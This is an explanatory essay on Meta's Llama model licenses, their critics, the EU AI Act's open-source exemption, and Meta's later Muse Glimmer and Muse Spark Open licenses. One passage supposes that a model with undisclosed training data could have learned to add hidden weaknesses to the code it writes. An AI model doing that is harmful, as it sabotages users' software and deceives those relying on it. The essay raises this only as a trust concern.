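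Lambert agreed with much of Zuckerberg's essay. He thought the benefits to developers were already widely accepted, and he supported releasing current models openly and quickly so that scientists and regulators could study them. He believed that crippling open models in the United States would do more harm than good until someone could measure near-catastrophic risks from AI. He also endorsed the essay's passage on China.

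Lambert wrote that Zuckerberg's essay used storytelling to "oversell the role of Meta AI". Many people can each contribute a small piece to an operating system, but a language model needs one organization to train it. Spisak's examples do not really answer this, since outsiders can find flaws or invent methods while Meta still decides what goes into the next Llama. Lambert also pointed out that open-source AI depends on Nvidia's chips and software and on Hugging Face before it depends on Llama. Developers could switch models easily, so he expected them to use whichever was best at the time. In April 2025, he concluded in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that Llama was "no longer the open standard".

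### What the label is worth in European law

Lambert wrote in August 2024 that Llama would stay popular whether or not it was technically open source. He thought a definition of open source would matter more for regulation, because lawmakers could write exceptions for models that met it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law that month, already relieves developers of some duties if they release a model under a "free and open-source licence".

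Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, suspected that this was one reason Meta wanted the label, calling the EU's exceptions "another driver" for Zuckerberg in The New Stack's *Why Open Source AI Has No Meaning* (2024). Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, found the theory credible after reading the relevant passages, which describe the freedoms a license must grant without naming any licenses. He then added a correction from Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta had misused the term since at least 2017, with a custom license for its web software React. The exemption can't be the whole explanation, since Meta called Llama 2 open source a year before the act became law.

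The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on 18 July 2025 with examples of terms that disqualify a license from the exemption. One is "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as requiring an additional license above a certain number of monthly active users. The Commission does not name Meta, but this almost exactly describes Llama's cap. The guidelines also rule out research-only licenses, bans on redistribution, separate commercial licenses for particular uses, and charges for use above a certain scale.

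The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about restrictions on use. It lets developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. Parts of Meta's acceptable use policy might therefore pass. The display rule looks like the kind of credit the Commission allows. The naming rule is harder to judge, especially for models trained only on Llama's outputs, and none of the Commission's examples covers it.

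The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer that qualifies for the exemption does not have to write technical documentation for regulators, provide documentation to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

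The largest Llama 3.1 model could not qualify for these exemptions under any license. The act withholds them from models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 for 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion fragments. The 70-billion-weight model comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 on the same amount of text, so the license does matter for that model and the 8-billion-weight version. Since Meta released them before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

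The Commission reasons that releasing a model under an open-source license does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, so even developers who qualify must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on. If Meta moved the two smaller models to Apache 2.0, it could avoid the technical documentation but would still have to publish the summary.

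## Later Llama licenses and Meta's use of Apache 2.0, 2024 to 2026

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeat the Llama 3.1 terms nearly word for word. Developers could still train other models on Llama's outputs, and they still had to follow the naming and display rules. Meta kept the user cap at 700 million and still counted users in the month before each release.

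The larger change was in the acceptable use policy, which Meta publishes separately from the license. In his April 2025 post on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that Meta had blocked access to Llama 3.2 from Europe, and that Europeans could download Llama 4 but not use its "vision capabilities". The Llama 4 restriction is broader than he described. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted its opening, which withholds "the rights granted under Section 1(a)" for "any multimodal models included in Llama 4", meaning models that take in images as well as text. Section 1(a) grants all the rights to use, copy, modify and share the model. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so a German company that downloaded one had no right to run it, even on plain text.

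The exclusion of European users does not appear in the license itself, which grants "worldwide" rights and even names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the other party to the agreement for users in the European Economic Area. The commenter concluded that Llama 4 was still not open source. The exclusion looks like a plainer case of discrimination against a group than the user cap, since it shut out European hobbyists and small firms as well as large ones. Lambert put only part of the blame on Meta, because many companies were dealing with side effects of the EU's AI Act.

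### Who put "Llama" first

In 2024, Lambert expected most organizations to follow the naming rule and individuals to do as they liked. His own institute, Ai2, followed it. He had made up the name "Llama-3-tulu-3-70B" to show how odd the rule was, and Ai2 later released a model called "Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B". The download page for a larger version, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B*, includes Meta's copyright notice and a statement that the Llama 3.1 license applies. The words "Built with Llama" do not appear there, though Meta also accepts them on a related website or in a blog post.

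Meta got less publicity from this than Lambert had feared. Ai2 put "Llama" first in the download name, so people who find the model in a list of downloads see Meta's brand first. But Ai2 called the model "Tülu 3" nearly everywhere else, including in its tables of test results and in the title of the research paper, on which Lambert is the first author. People who read or cite the paper may therefore not see Meta's brand first. In the standard instructions for its demos, Ai2 also tells the model that it is Tulu 3, built by the Allen Institute for AI.

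The same page shows that the Tulu 3 models are subject to Google's and Alibaba's terms as well as Meta's, because Ai2 trained them partly on outputs from Gemma and Qwen. Ai2 added a note that it had improved the models using Qwen 2.5. It could comply with all three sets of terms because only Meta's required a particular first word in the models' names.

Other developers were less careful about Meta's requirement that model names begin with "Llama". Ai2 compared its 70-billion-weight model with a fine-tuned Llama that Nous Research had named "Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B". In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from its own R1 model and released them as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B" and "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B". Both companies told users plainly what they had built on, but neither followed the naming rule as written.

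Lambert was therefore right about Ai2 but wrong about at least two well-known developers. A few prominent models are weak evidence about the many smaller ones that people have built on Llama. His expectation about individuals is even harder to test, because someone who trains a model on Llama's answers without saying so looks the same as someone who never used Llama.

Meta could have ended the licenses of developers who chose other names, but there is no well-known case of it doing so. Henderson and Lemley had found no lawsuit over terms of this kind by 2024. The DeepSeek models would have been an easy first case, since their names alone show that DeepSeek used Llama but did not put "Llama" first.

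### The license as a handicap in 2025

By the time Meta released Llama 4, on 5 April 2025, developers had good alternatives with fewer conditions. On Interconnects, Lambert called the Llama license "onerous" and contrasted it with the MIT license, a very short open-source license that DeepSeek used for its latest flagship model. He listed the naming rule, the duty to pass on the Llama license, the limits on use, and the "Built with Llama" branding "if used commercially". He was wrong to limit the branding rule to commercial use, because it applies to anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it, whether or not they charge for it.

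Lambert had also become more worried about the effect on businesses. In July 2024 he called naming and derivative licensing a "non-factor" for most companies, until a reader corrected him. He now thought companies wanting to run a model on their own computers would be sensitive to "the extra legal risk".

Lambert did not spell out the risk, but section 5.c of the Llama 4 license would concern a company's lawyers. If a third party brings a claim against Meta over a licensee's use of Llama, the licensee has to cover Meta's costs. A licensee also loses its rights under the license if it sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's intellectual property. A newspaper that used Llama in its newsroom would soon have to stop if it sued Meta for infringing the copyright in its articles.

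Lambert objected less to Llama 4's license than to the models and how Meta released them. The two models needed too much memory for hobbyists and academics, who had been among Llama's most loyal users, whereas Alibaba offered Qwen 2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Meta had also advertised a high score on a public chatbot ranking, but had obtained the score with a version it did not release. Lambert thought Meta had lost its position mainly by "not releasing enough models frequently enough". On 28 April he titled his next post on a major release *Qwen 3: The new open standard*, according to the Interconnects archive.

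Willison (2025) thought the license mattered more. On 20 April he wrote that Llama now had "very real competition" from Gemma 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and that its "janky license" was becoming "much more of a liability". He thought the terms were just limiting enough that they could lead someone to choose another model.

Lambert took a similar view in May 2025 in a post about Chinese open models, which Willison quoted. He argued that people greatly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models came from China. The best alternatives for these companies were Llama and Gemma, which both had "very restrictive licenses" compared with the Chinese models. He wrote that these licenses were "proportionally likely to block an IT department from approving a model", apparently meaning that a more restrictive license made refusal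 more likely.

This is an informed impression, and Lambert gave no count of refusals in the passage. He also had a stake in it, which he admitted, as he saw a "huge opportunity" for permissively licensed models from Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and his own institute. His inclusion of Gemma complicates Willison's argument, since a company that rejected Llama over its terms might have objected to Google's too. But Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen all offered models on easier terms, so Willison's broader point holds.

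### Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0

Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but initially did not make the weights available for download. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from the Llama models, though Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Willison noted that people could use Muse Spark on Meta's site after logging in with Facebook or Instagram. Meta did not offer general access for developers until July.

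On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a single consumer graphics card, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". According to Saini, Amanda Brock of OpenUK also thought the terms were "markedly different from Llama".

Apache 2.0 asks little of people who pass a model on. They have to include the license, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. It removes most of the old complaints about Llama:

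| Term in the Llama 4 license or use policy | Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Companies above 700 million monthly users must ask Meta | Companies of any size may use it |
| Released models made with Llama or its outputs must have "Llama" first in their names | Developers may choose any name |
| Products that contain Llama must show "Built with Llama" | No advertising notice |
| Meta prohibits a list of uses | No limits on the purpose of use |
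| EU users get no rights to the multimodal models | Same rights everywhere |

The company in the earlier example could train Heron on Muse Glimmer's answers and release it as "Heron". The Japanese team behind LLM-jp-4 had ruled out training data made with Llama because of the naming rule and the user cap, but neither reason would apply to Muse Glimmer. The license should also no longer prevent the model from qualifying for the EU's open-source exemption.

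But a license cannot settle Lambert's other objection, that Meta did not disclose its training data. Meta describes Muse Glimmer's data in one sentence on the model's download page, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*. It lists publicly available data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products and services, which Meta's staff and outside vendors had "curated and enriched". This is more informative than "publicly available", Meta's description of the data for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but it is still far from what the Open Source Initiative requires, because Meta names no dataset and does not explain how it selected or filtered the material. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) nevertheless called the model open source.

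The missing details matter to businesses as well as scientists. Discussing Lambert's May 2025 post, Willison attributed distrust of Chinese models to their undisclosed training data. Nobody outside the developer can rule out that such a model has learned to add hidden weaknesses to the code it writes. The same is true of Meta's Muse Glimmer, though an American company may be more willing to trust Meta.

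According to Verdict, Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly by "logit distillation" from Muse Spark. In this method, the smaller model learns to match the probabilities that the larger one assigns to each possible next fragment of text, which carry more information than the finished text does. In August, an outsider could not have repeated the training even with all the data, because they would also have needed Muse Spark, whose weights Meta had not yet released.

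### A custom license again for Muse Spark Open

On the day it released Muse Glimmer, Meta said it would open the weights of its more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It did so about nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's engineers explained in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the release is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training to make it harder to misuse. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time.

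This time Meta wrote another license of its own, the "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms", instead of using Apache 2.0. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), these terms "allow many developers to use the model for free". "Many" suggests some developers will have to pay or ask for permission, as large companies did with Llama. If so, the license would fail the Open Source Initiative's test, and probably the European Commission's. Meta called the model "open-weight" in the announcement, but its PyTorch team described it as "a top open source choice for safety".

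The announcement mentions neither a naming rule nor whether developers may train other models on Muse Spark Open's outputs. Zuckerberg had defended such training in an August essay, when OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the US government for help against large-scale distillation. He wrote that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Meta's own licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3, however, had restricted the use of those models' outputs to train other models.

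There is no good evidence that Lambert, Willison and other critics caused Meta's move to Apache 2.0. Zuckerberg's stated reason was national competition. He wanted American open-source models to be the best in the world, and Fortune (2026) described the essay as part of a "coordinated media blitz". Constellation Research thought that Meta had also noticed businesses' rising AI costs and their wish for more control over the models they use. Competition could have pushed Meta toward easier terms without the critics. Meta also wrote a new custom license two months later, which it probably would not have done if the critics had persuaded it to give up such licenses.

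Meta may have had a commercial reason for treating the two models differently. By August it was charging developers $1.25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2, according to Willison. Other companies now host Muse Spark Open and can compete with Meta for the same customers. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta could afford to give its models away is weaker now that it has such sales to protect. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has also kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Muse Wonder came out shortly before Muse Spark Open.

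Two days after the October release, Lambert (2026) welcomed Muse Spark Open in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* as the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He opened the post with the competition between countries rather than the license. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk by about half. He wrote that American open models had gone from largely irrelevant to "behind but relevant" for users who need the best performance.

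Lambert's concern about IT departments may still apply. A company that avoids Chinese models can now use Muse Glimmer under standard terms that its lawyers probably already know, but if it needs the stronger model, they will have to read another license written by Meta.
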